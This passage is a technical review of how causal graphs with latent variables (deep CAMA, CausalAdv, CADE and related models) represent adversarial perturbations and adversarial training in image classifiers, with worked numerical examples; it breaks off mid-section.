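# Causal graphs with latent variables as models of adversarial perturbations in image classification

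## Adversarial perturbations and causal models

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes the image's pixels and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Since about 2020, some researchers have used causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe how such images are made. Their graphs include latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the identity of the pictured object, the lighting, and the perturbation itself. The researchers hope that modeling how an image is produced will explain why classifiers fail and help prevent those failures.

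### Norm-bounded attacks

Write X for the natural image, Y for its correct label, E for the perturbation and X̃ = X + E for the perturbed image. Let h be the classifier, θ its parameters, and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. An attacker who may alter every pixel, but none by more than a limit ε, looks for

E_adv = the E that maximises L(h(X + E; θ), Y), subject to ‖E‖∞ ≤ ε.

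The symbol ‖E‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers call an attack norm-bounded if it keeps ‖E‖∞, or another measure of size such as the Euclidean length of E, within a limit ε. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores them in 255 steps, so the CIFAR-10 attacker can change each value by up to eight steps.

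*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why small perturbations can fool a classifier. It starts with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of n pixels. The attacker raises pixels with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum moves by εmn. For a given m, the shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.25, this attack raised a linear classifier's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

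A weighted sum of the pixels can approximate a neural network near a given image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this approximation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and sets E = ε · sign(gradient). Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, gave to a photograph. It is doubtful that linearity is the real explanation for such errors. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires, although FGSM still works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger, iterated form of FGSM. At each iteration, it takes a small step in the sign of the gradient and moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to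 the limit.

Both methods need the gradient, so the attacker must know θ, which is called the white-box setting. A black-box attacker does not know θ and must either attack a substitute network and hope that the perturbation transfers, or submit images to the classifier and observe its outputs.

### Adversarial training and its measurement

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

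min over θ of the average, over pairs (X, Y), of [ max over ‖E‖∞ ≤ ε of L(h(X + E; θ), Y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on images that are attacked at each step using the network's current parameters. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation of that image produces a large loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. They restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

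Their best networks from 2017 kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against white-box attacks, and above 95% and 64% against black-box attacks.

Such percentages are robust accuracies, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack. A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows one way this happens. Some networks produce scores so large that the probability of the chosen label rounds to 1. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to 0, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing the classifier's decisions, and the apparent robustness disappears.

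Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that runs without hand-tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step size (one uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores), a third white-box attack, FAB, and Square Attack, a black-box method that only queries the classifier. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

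AutoAttack was proposed as a minimal test for new defences and was not claimed to be the strongest possible attack. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used an automatic search to build attack ensembles that beat the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. AutoAttack remains in common use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark and relies on it.

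### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) describes where X comes from through a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write these equations with the sign := to mark an assignment, meaning that the right-hand side produces the left and not the reverse. The noise terms represent whatever the model leaves out and are assumed to be independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph.

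Morpho-MNIST makes a convenient example. It is a variant of MNIST in which a program sets the slant, thickness and brightness of each digit, so that researchers know the true SCM completely, as *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) points out. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, built a version in which the slant depends on the digit. Without thickness and brightness, and with C for the digit and S for the slant in degrees, it comes down to this:

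- C := N_C, a digit from 0 to 9
- S := −27 + 6C + 3N_S, where N_S is a draw from the standard normal distribution
- X := f(C, S, N_X), where N_X is a handwritten original that f redraws with slant S

Content C commonly denotes the causes of an image that determine its label, and style S denotes the other causes. The graph has the arrows C → S, C → X and S → X, and also C → Y if a label Y records the digit. All four variables are known in Morpho-MNIST, but only X and Y are known in a collection of photographs, where C and S are latent.

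Under these equations, zeros lean about 27 degrees one way and nines about 27 degrees the other. If we condition on S = 0 by selecting the images whose slant is almost exactly zero, about 98% of them will be fours and fives, because only those digits have an average slant within three degrees of upright. A hard intervention, written do(S=0), instead sets the slant of every image to zero, whatever the digit, so all ten digits appear among the upright images, each as often as it did before the intervention. It replaces the equation for S with S := 0 and leaves the other equations alone. A soft intervention replaces the equation for S with a different one, such as S := 27 − 6C + 3N_S, so that the slant still depends on the digit but in the opposite direction.

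The difference matters a good deal to a classifier. One that ignored the shape of the strokes and read only the slant would name the right digit about 71% of the time under the original equations, if all digits are equally common. Under do(S=0) it would do no better than guessing, at 10%. Under the soft intervention it would fall to about 3%. (Rasal and colleagues avoided so tight a link in their actual data by drawing the slant from ordinary MNIST in about a fifth of the images, so that every digit occurs at every slant.)

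In this example, slant (S) and label (Y) are associated although neither causes the other. The digit (C) causes both, so it is a confounder. An analyst who can observe C can remove the association between S and Y by comparing only images of the same digit. If C is missing from the data, the analyst cannot make that comparison, and C is a hidden confounder, usually written U.

An analyst cannot tell from observational data alone which causal graph is correct. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with the correlation between storks and human births across Europe: storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. All three graphs can produce the same observations, but they differ in what happens under an intervention. The graph is therefore in part the modeller's assumption, and a wrong graph gives wrong answers. *Deep Structural Causal Models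 for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) gives an example using digits whose stroke thickness determines their brightness. Intervening on thickness changed both features in a model with the right arrows, but left the image unchanged in a model without any arrow into the image.

A collider is a variable with two causes, the reverse of a confounder. Unlike holding a confounder fixed, which removes an association, holding a collider fixed can create one. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed in separate rooms and a lamp lights whenever at least one shows heads. The coins are independent, but not among the tosses where the lamp is lit. In those cases, the first coin shows heads two times in three. If the second coin is tails, the first must be heads, and if the second is heads, the first has a one-half chance of being heads.

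An image is a collider, since content and style both cause it. A handwritten stroke could be a leaning 1 or an upright 7, so once the pixels are known, knowing the slant helps identify the digit. Content and style are dependent given the image even if they are independent beforehand, as they are in the graph that Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) used in *CausalAdv* to explain adversarial errors.

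### Random changes, interventions and worst cases

"Robust" can mean several things, and arguments about causal defences often turn on which of them is at issue.

Classifiers tolerate random changes to the pixels, such as sensor noise, surprisingly well. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers, and for others whose decision boundaries curve only gently, noise in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful perturbation before it causes an error, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 28 × 28 digit, that is a factor of 28. Random increases and decreases mostly cancel in the weighted sum, while the attacker's changes all push it the same way. Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will resist attacks. Training on noise also does little to prevent errors under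 attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had a network that misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9% in a network of the same kind, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. Fawzi and colleagues' result also implies that an attacker who can change the image only within a randomly chosen subspace, with one hundredth of the dimensions, needs a perturbation just ten times as long as the minimum.

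Unlike an adversarial perturbation, an intervention on a cause, such as the lighting, changes the pixels through the equation that produces the image, so shadows move and surfaces brighten together. Schölkopf and colleagues measure robustness to such interventions by the classifier's highest expected loss over a set of distributions, each produced by an intervention on the causal model. They note that adversarial training fits the same formula if the set includes attacks, but they have natural interventions in mind. A change of lighting can shift nearly every pixel by far more than ε, and robustness within ε then does not guarantee robustness to that change.

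Conversely, a worst-case change of pixels within ε need not match any lighting, slant or viewpoint that the causal model can produce. A classifier could therefore withstand every intervention on those causes and still fail against PGD. Robustness to the worst case does cover random changes within the same ε. Robey treats perturbations and natural distribution shifts in separate parts of his thesis, with different algorithms for each.

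The causal literature uses "identifiable" in two senses. A causal effect is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the model's assumptions, determines its value. A latent variable is identifiable if every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the observed distribution recovers the same variable, up to harmless changes such as relabelling its values. The second condition is hard to meet for images because, as Rasal and colleagues recount, methods that learn from unlabelled data cannot separate the latent factors without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

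Much depends on how the adversarial perturbation enters the model. It might be a variable with its own causes, including the classifier's parameters, or a change to an existing latent cause. It is also unclear what can be recovered from images and labels when content, style and perturbation are all hidden. Even if a classifier follows the causal structure, its equations are still neural networks fitted to data, and Schölkopf and colleagues concede that an attack may exploit the errors of that fit. This leaves open what such a classifier could guarantee against an attacker who knows θ and may choose any E within ε.

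## Where a perturbation enters the causal graph

An attacker can change a picture of a digit by turning the paper before photographing it, adding small numbers to the photograph's pixels, or having a generative model redraw the scene with a different shadow. All three change the pixels, but they act on different equations of the SCM and involve different assumptions about what the attacker controls. Researchers have built a causal model for each.

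### A manipulation variable without causes

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the deep causal manipulation augmented model, or deep CAMA. They started from a plain failure. A network trained on centred MNIST digits misreads shifted ones, and training it on horizontal shifts can make it worse at vertical ones. Their model gives an image three causes:

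- Y, the label, such as the digit
- M, the manipulation variable, such as a rotation or a shift, which an outsider can set
- Z, every other cause, such as handwriting, which an outsider cannot set

The image is X := f(Y, Z, M, N_X). The only arrows run from Y, Z and M to X, so the joint distribution is p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m). Z and M together make up what is elsewhere called style S. The label Y takes the place of content C, so it is a cause of the image rather than a record of a cause. The single variable X represents the natural image when M = 0 and the perturbed image otherwise.

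In this model, a valid perturbation is an intervention on M, and the new image is generated from the changed M and the original Y and Z. Intervening on Y or its causes would change the correct label. By definition, the attacker cannot manipulate Z; the paper gives a genetic cause as an example. The defender can rely on the function f, which stays the same whatever value the attacker gives M. Deep CAMA therefore tries to infer M from the image and then find the label that best accounts for the rest.

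The assumption that M has no causes looks false for much real data. In the Morpho-MNIST example above, the slant depends on the digit. Zhang, Zhang and Li draw two more graphs for such cases, one with an arrow Y → M and one with a hidden common cause of Y and M. They keep the simple graph because do(M = m) removes every arrow into M. That argument works if the attacker picks a value of M without regard to the digit. It fails if the attacker rotates the sixes but not the ones, because M then depends on Y again.

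### A perturbation computed from the image, the label and the classifier

In CausalAdv, Zhang, Gong and colleagues let the image come into existence first and perturb it afterwards:

- X := f(C, S, N_X), with C and S independent
- Y := a function of C
- E := 𝓜(X, Y, θ, U_E)
- X̃ := X + E

The script 𝓜 is a function, unrelated to the manipulation variable M. U_E is the noise term of E, for example the random starting point of PGD. The other three causes of E are the image to be changed, the label to be avoided and the network to be fooled. The researchers drew this graph from background knowledge because methods that infer a graph from data work poorly on anything as high-dimensional as images.

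Setting do(E=0) returns the natural images, and replacing 𝓜 with an attack on a given classifier produces the adversarial distribution. A separate condition requires valid perturbations E to lie in a chosen set, which for this paper means the norm-bounded attacks. This condition is needed because no arrow leads from E to Y, so the label in this graph stays the same however large E becomes, even if E turns a cat into a dog. The size limit ε prevents such a change.

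A footnote in the paper explains how to get other attacks by deleting causes of E. Without θ, the graph describes black-box attacks, which use only X and Y. Without X, it describes universal attacks, which apply one perturbation to many images. Without Y and θ, it describes a fixed transformation of X that tests the classifier's sensitivity near each image.

Deleting the arrow θ → E does not fully describe black-box attacks, and deleting X → E does not fully describe universal ones. Square Attack adjusts E using the victim's outputs, so E still depends on θ. A transfer attack computes E on a substitute network, which has usually learned from images similar to the victim's, so the training data remain a hidden confounder of θ and E even after the arrow between them is deleted. If E depends on Y but not on X, there is one perturbation per label, so a single perturbation for all images requires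 deleting Y → E as well.

### Interventions on the latent causes of the image

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, argue that real-world attackers can rarely change pixels directly, and that changing one feature while holding the rest fixed often gives an impossible example. Changing an applicant's income in a credit file, for example, also changes the debt-to-income ratio. In their method, CADE, the attacker intervenes on a cause and then works out every consequence.

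Their argument begins with ordinary numerical variables. Suppose x₁ causes y, and y and x₃ both cause x₂:

- y := x₁ + noise
- x₂ := y + x₃ + noise

If every variance is 1, the best linear prediction of y is (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/2. Raising x₂ by 2 raises the prediction by 1, although y has not changed. Raising x₃ by 2 also raises x₂ by 2, so the two effects cancel and the prediction does not change. An attacker who raised x₃ by 2 without updating x₂ would lower the prediction by 1, but the equations do not produce such a data point. Cai and colleagues call the predictor that uses x₁ alone the most robust one, but its squared error on ordinary data is twice that of the best linear predictor.

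Three propositions generalise the example. By the first, the only variables that matter for predicting y from everything else are its causes, its effects and the other causes of its effects, which are called co-parents. By the second, an attacker should not change the causes of y, because that changes y itself. Intervening on an effect of y alters the conditional distribution p(y | x), but intervening on a co-parent that is not itself an effect of y does not. This follows from Bayes' rule, by which p(y | x) is proportional to the equation for y multiplied by the equations for its effects. Replacing the co-parent's own equation makes no difference because that equation does not contain y, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

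This proof applies to an attacker who sets the variable without using y. A white-box attacker follows the gradient of the loss on the true label, so the new equation contains y and no longer drops out. In a synthetic regression task with eight variables, the co-parent attack still did no damage even with gradients available, while attacking one effect of y did about as much damage as attacking two.

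For images, the relevant variables are latent and all of them cause the image, so every latent cause other than y is a co-parent. The third proposition is therefore weaker. Interventions on the latent causes can change p(y | x) only if they change the joint distribution of those causes. Cai and colleagues add that such a change will alter p(y | x) except by coincidence. This seems wrong for the images that matter most. If every image shows its label unmistakably, p(y | x) assigns probability 1 to that label, even if cats now appear on beaches more often than they did in training. An attack can still succeed on such images, but only because the network approximates p(y | x) badly away from its training data.

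To attack an image, CADE encodes it into latent causes, recovers their noise terms, sets the chosen cause, recomputes whatever depends on it and decodes the result. Cai and colleagues tried this on synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a lamp and a shadow, where the classifier has to name the pendulum's angle. The published equations for the shadow's length simplify to

length = 9.5 (sin y + cos y / tan z),

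where y is the pendulum's angle and z the lamp's. With y = 30° and z = 60°, the shadow is 9.5 units long. Moving the lamp to 75° shortens it to about 7, as it would in a real room. Setting the shadow to 7 and leaving the lamp at 60° gives a scene that cannot occur, and a classifier that trusted the lamp and the shadow would infer an angle of about 10°.

Attacks on the shadow worked best, as the theory predicts. With full access to the parameters of a ResNet-50, a common image network, attacks that changed the shadow's length succeeded on 98.6% of images, and attacks that changed the lamp's angle succeeded on 75.3%. On the same images, changing the shadow's length still succeeded 96.3% of the time against a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, while PGD perturbations succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Adversarial training had prepared the network for small changes to each pixel,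 but moving a shadow makes larger changes.

The lamp result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Random lamp positions, chosen without any model, fooled the networks 58% to 59% of the time, although moving the lamp breaks none of the equations. The task has 50 labels for a range of 45°, so each covers about 0.9° if the intervals are equal, and a slight inaccuracy in the redrawn pendulum can push it over a boundary. Cai and colleagues partly blame imperfect generated images. Such imperfections may also explain some of the shadow attacks' success.

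On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify whether a face is young. CADE fooled the ResNet-50 on 75.8% of images, compared with 100% for PGD. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, CADE succeeded on 47.0% of images and PGD on 0.5%. One altered face looks more feminine but keeps its receding hairline, a combination that is rare in the data. The team attributes CADE's weaker white-box result to an incomplete causal graph, and concedes that obtaining the graph is an open problem. This is the method's main limitation, since both the generator and the choice of target depend on the graph.

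### A rotated 6, a sticker and a gradient

A handwritten 6 turned upside down reads as a 9. Rotation is one of deep CAMA's own examples of M, so do(M = 180°) is a valid perturbation, yet Y remains 6 because no causal path leads from M or X to Y. If half of all sixes and nines were upside down, even the best possible classifier would get half of those shapes wrong. The scheme of Cai and colleagues also allows this rotation, because it treats rotation as a latent cause that is neither the label nor a cause of it, and an attacker may set such a cause to any value. CausalAdv excludes the case only because the rotation changes many pixels by far more than ε. One could limit M to, say, 45° in either direction, but that limit comes from knowing how people read digits, not from the graph. For the label to change with the rotation, the graph would need an arrow from the perturbed image to the label,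 through the person who reads it, and none of the three models has one.

Deep CAMA suits a sticker on a road sign well, because someone applies the sticker before the camera takes the picture, so the light and the viewing angle affect it as they affect the sign. Zhang, Zhang and Li mention stickers among the things that do not disturb human recognition. CausalAdv can represent the sticker only awkwardly, as the difference between a photograph with it and one without. That difference depends on the optics of the scene and changes pixels by far more than ε. For Cai and colleagues, the sticker is one more latent cause if the generator has learned to draw stickers. A problem arises when someone designs the sticker's pattern against a particular network, because M then has θ among its causes. If the designer makes different stickers for stop signs and speed limits, Y is also a cause of M.

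CausalAdv was designed for perturbations like those PGD computes, but they fit less easily into deep CAMA. Zhang, Zhang and Li describe adversarial attacks as a kind of intervention on M, chosen to deceive the predictor. When testing FGSM and PGD, however, they warn that these are "not guaranteed to be valid attacks" under their definition, because the manipulation depends on Y and may change the true class. In the conclusion, they say that their design excludes gradient-based attacks, which depend on both the target and the victim model, and they leave the extension to future work.

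The statements can be reconciled. Any particular perturbation is some value of M, so a single attack looks like an intervention. But a rule that picks the value from Y and θ is a soft intervention that makes them causes of M, so the factorisation p(y) p(m) no longer holds. Deep CAMA infers the label on the assumption that M is independent of it, and PGD violates that assumption by design. The model was tested against FGSM and PGD, but any accuracy it keeps there is an experimental finding that the definition of validity gives no reason to expect.

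### The classifier's parameters as a cause

The arrow θ → E fits white-box attacks, because running PGD again after the defender changes the parameters produces a different perturbation. But an arrow in an SCM also implies that the equation for E stays the same when somebody changes θ. PGD with fixed settings meets this condition, but a determined attacker does not, because a new defence is a reason to change the attack. Croce and Hein rescaled the loss when large scores had made PGD ineffective, and Zhang, Gong and colleagues rewrote PGD's objective to include their own training loss when they tested their defence. In both cases a change on the defender's side led to a new 𝓜, and the graph has no arrow for that.

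Defining 𝓜 as the exact maximum of the loss over all allowed perturbations would make it stable, since the definition is the same for every θ. But real attacks only approximate that maximum, so the equation would describe an ideal opponent rather than a process that produces images.

The defender's side is also difficult to model, because θ has no causes in the CausalAdv graph, but adversarial training chooses θ by its performance on attacked images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still takes this min-max objective as its starting point. E and θ therefore depend on each other, and a causal graph of this kind allows no loops. One solution is to give each training step its own variables, so that θ₀ leads to E₀, which leads to θ₁, then E₁, and so on. That graph is accurate but very large. The other solution is to freeze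 θ after training and describe a single deployed network. Zhang, Gong and colleagues do this when they define an adversarial distribution for each θ, and then they train by searching over θ.

The graph therefore describes the world as long as the network and the attack algorithm are both fixed. If either side can change its method, the situation becomes a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds, and the graph covers only one response.

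### Graphs proposed since late 2024

More recent work mostly rearranges these models. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) extends deep CAMA by giving it both the image and the features that a pre-trained network extracts from it. In the paper's text, white-box attackers generate M from the label, the inputs and θ, as in CausalAdv, but the equations still use p(m) p(z) p(y), where M has no causes. The paper also uses one symbol for the image before and after the attack, so X causes M and M causes X. CausalAdv avoids this loop by using separate variables, X and X̃. Unlike in the original deep CAMA, the network that infers M also receives the label, but this does not repair the model, in which M and Y remain independent.

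In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the CausalAdv graph, which they call "well-recognized", to explain a classifier's predictions. They look for the smallest meaningful change to an image that would flip the prediction. In their version of the graph, the perturbation depends on the predicted label instead of the true one, and an arrow runs from C to the prediction, although a classifier computes its prediction from X and θ. Zhang, Gong and colleagues assume that an attack leaves content alone, whereas Qiao and colleagues penalise changes to style so that the perturbation will alter content. The graph fits this aim poorly because C comes before the perturbation, so C and the true label stay the same even when the new image shows something else.

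*Adaptive Causal Alignment* instead uses causal language to distinguish the foreground object, which Luo and colleagues treat as causal, from the background, which they treat as a sometimes useful and sometimes misleading clue. They define the perturbation by the usual norm-bounded maximisation. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026), which concerns object detection, uses FGSM perturbations as stand-ins for features that have no causal link to the label. It notes that such a perturbation is still associated with a label through the model, since adding it makes the network more confident of a chosen wrong answer. Deep CAMA leaves out this path through θ.

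*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) is closest to the work of Cai and colleagues. It uses a deep SCM, whose equations are neural networks, to produce counterfactual images. These test whether a classifier withstands changes in nuisance variables, the causes that should not affect its answer. The latent variables belong to the image's noise term, and a separate component predicts the causal variables from the image when the data lack them. The method therefore needs less labelled data, but the researcher still has to decide which variable causes which.

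## The distribution of adversarial images as an intervention

In the CausalAdv graph, the natural and adversarial distributions differ only in the equation for E. Writing out their probabilities shows what an attack can change.

### Two distributions from one graph

Multiply the probabilities of the variables in the order in which the graph produces them:

P(c) P(s) P(x | c, s) P(y | c) P(e | x, y, θ), with x̃ = x + e.

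Only the last factor involves the attack. Summing the product of the other four over content and style gives P(x, y), the distribution of natural images and labels, so

P(x̃, y) = Σₓ P(x, y) · P(E = x̃ − x | x, y, θ).

In words: draw a natural image with its label, add a perturbation, and keep the label.

Under do(E=0), the second factor is 1 when x = x̃ and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives P(x, y). Zhang and colleagues replace 𝓜 with a mechanism that returns E_adv, the worst valid perturbation for a given network, and the formula then gives the adversarial distribution P_θ(X̃, Y), where θ identifies the network. If the mechanism instead returns random noise that does not depend on X, Y or θ, the formula gives the distribution of noisy images.

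The labels occur in the same proportions in all of these distributions, because no arrow runs from E to Y. The probability of each label given the pixels, P(Y | X̃), can change, because an attack may give an image of one class pixels that used to belong to another class.

### An example with two pixels

In a simple example, each image has two pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey so that values can be negative. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image is x = y(1, 0.2). A linear classifier with weights w = (w₁, w₂) computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the label to be the score's sign. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3.

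The worst perturbation for a linear classifier is exactly E = −yε sign(w), a lemma in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022). It depends on the label and the signs of the weights, but not on the image.

| Weights w | Score of x | Perturbation E | Attacked image x̃ | Score of x̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | 2.6y | −0.3y(1, 1) | y(0.7, −0.1) | −0.1y |
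| (1, −1) | 0.8y | −0.3y(1, −1) | y(0.7, 0.5) | 0.2y |

Both classifiers label every natural image correctly, so we cannot tell them apart using natural data. Under attack, (1, 8) mislabels every image and (1, −1) mislabels none. The true label of x̃ is still y in both rows, because the attack changed only the pixels.

Each classifier correctly labels the images made to attack the other. The classifier (1, 8) scores the images y(0.7, 0.5) at 4.7y, and (1, −1) scores the images y(0.7, −0.1) at 0.8y. A test that reused images prepared against (1, −1) would therefore make (1, 8) look perfectly robust. If each pixel instead changes by a uniformly random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, (1, 8) errs on only about 0.2% of images.

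With w₁ = 1, a classifier correctly labels the images produced by attacking it whenever w₂ is between −1.4 and 7. Attacking (1, 4) produces the same images as attacking (1, 8), because their weights have the same signs, but (1, 4) labels them correctly, with a score of 0.3y. So the adversarial distribution of a linear classifier shifts only when retraining changes the sign of a weight, and robust accuracy can change without any shift. In a deep network, the signs of the gradient differ from image to image, and retraining will almost always flip some of them.

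### Training against a distribution that moves

In the natural data, a positive second pixel goes with the label +1. It goes with −1 in the adversarial distribution of (1, 8), and with +1 again in that of (1, −1). A defender who trains on the attacked images from one round therefore learns a rule that the next round may reverse.

Balcan and colleagues analyse this as a game in which the attacker and defender take turns, each playing the best response to the other's last move. They call a feature non-robust if its average within a class has an absolute value of at most ε, as the average of 0.2 does here. They prove that if the weight on such a feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and if it is negative, it is zero or positive in the next.

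Suppose that, in each round of the two-pixel example, the defender fits a lightly regularised support vector machine, a linear classifier that makes the margin between the classes as wide as possible. On the images y(0.7, −0.1), its weights are about (1.4, −0.2). The attacker responds with y(0.7, 0.5), and refitting on these gives about (0.95, 0.68). The attacker then returns to y(0.7, −0.1), and the cycle repeats forever. Both classifiers withstand the attacks made against them, so here the cycle does no damage. Balcan and colleagues also prove that when non-robust features are numerous and the regularisation is strong enough, the weights never settle and a substantial share of the weight stays on features that the attacker controls.

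The game has an equilibrium. If the attacker sends y(0.7, 0), the best weights are about (1.43, 0), and against those weights no allowed perturbation does more harm. Balcan and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists in their setting, that it puts no weight on non-robust features, and that all equilibria share the same classifier. A defender can reach a robust classifier directly by substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimising the result, but no such formula exists for deep networks.

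Zhang and colleagues propose to train the network until P_θ(Y | X̃) matches P(Y | X). To compare the two, they assume that, because perturbations are small, natural and attacked images cover the same set of possible images. This assumption fails in the two-pixel example, where no attacked image is also a natural image. The pixels also determine the label with certainty under both distributions, whichever classifier is under attack. A mismatch between the two conditional distributions therefore cannot explain why (1, 8) fails and (1, −1) does not.

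The objective they actually minimise avoids this problem because it compares each distribution with the classifier's own predictions. It is the classification loss on attacked images plus γ times the loss on natural images, along with terms for style. If γ is zero and the style terms are removed, it is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues.

### Generators of perturbations

A mechanism for E can also be a trained network with a hidden random input. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019) built one in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, without drawing a causal graph. An encoder network maps the image to a normal distribution over a short vector z, the latent code. A decoder network maps a random draw of z to a perturbation, which is added to the image. In the graph, the randomness in z corresponds to the noise U_E.

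The generator trains against one frozen classifier. One term of its loss reaches its minimum once some wrong label outscores the correct one. Other terms penalize the Euclidean length of the perturbation and the distance between the distribution of z and a standard normal distribution. The length penalty replaces the limit ε, so perturbations have no fixed maximum size, and the success rates are not comparable with robust accuracies at a fixed ε.

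On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 92% of training images and 81% of test images, while PGD succeeded on all the training images. PGD runs a separate optimisation for every image, whereas the trained generator needs only one pass, even for an image it has never seen. Without the random code, the generator succeeded on more training images (97%) but fewer test images (67%). When Bose and colleagues drew up to 100 new codes for test images on which the first attempt had failed, the attack succeeded on 71% of them.

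This generator represents P_θ for only one θ. A generator trained against the classifier (1, 8) would keep producing y(0.7, −0.1) even if the classifier changed to (1, −1), which classifies those images correctly.

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, put a distribution of perturbations inside the training loop, where it can follow the classifier. For each image xᵢ they look for a distribution p(E) that lies entirely within ε and maximises

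average over p of L(h(xᵢ + E; θ), yᵢ) + λ · entropy(p).

The outer problem then adjusts θ to minimise this quantity. Without the entropy term, which measures how spread out p is, the best distribution puts all its probability on the single worst perturbation, and the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

If p can take any form, the best density within the limit is proportional to exp(L/λ). For the classifier (1, 8), let the loss be −y times the score and λ be 0.01, the value Dong and colleagues used. The perturbations then cluster near the corner −0.3y(1, 1), at an average distance from it of 0.01 in the first pixel and about 0.001 in the second. They spread more in the first pixel because the classifier is less sensitive to it.

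Real networks require approximations, and the team tried three:

- a separate squashed normal distribution for each image, fitted in seven steps with five random samples per step, which makes training about five times slower
- a network that reads the image and outputs the parameters of such a distribution
- a network that takes the image and a random code z and outputs a perturbation directly, much as the 2019 generator does

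On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, models trained with the three distributions correctly classified 50.6%, 50.0% and 49.8% of test images, respectively, under every white-box attack tried, compared with 48.3% for PGD training. The most flexible distribution was no better than the simplest. Against a better-tuned PGD baseline, which stops training early, the gain under a 100-step PGD attack fell to between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points. The perturbations seem more varied than those from PGD with random starting points, with an average distance between them of 1.95 compared with 1.56, but they were about equally strong as attacks.

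Dong and colleagues distinguish their method from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains on the worst-case distribution of the data as a whole. Their method finds one distribution per image and does not change the natural data. That per-image distribution is P(E | x, y, θ), the factor that the soft intervention replaces in the CausalAdv graph.

### Perturbation sets learned from pairs

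Norm-bounded attacks need a rule for which perturbations are valid, and nobody can write down such a rule for fog or evening light. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) learns it from pairs (x, x̃) where one image is a changed version of the other. Learning the set doesn't require a classifier, so changing the classifier affects only which perturbation the attacker chooses from the set.

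They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. The encoder sees both images and produces a normal distribution over the code z. The prior network sees only x and produces another, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The decoder g rebuilds x̃ from z and x. Training makes the reconstruction accurate and keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior's. The perturbation set is what the decoder produces from codes near the prior's mean:

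S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x)u, ‖u‖₂ ≤ ρ }.

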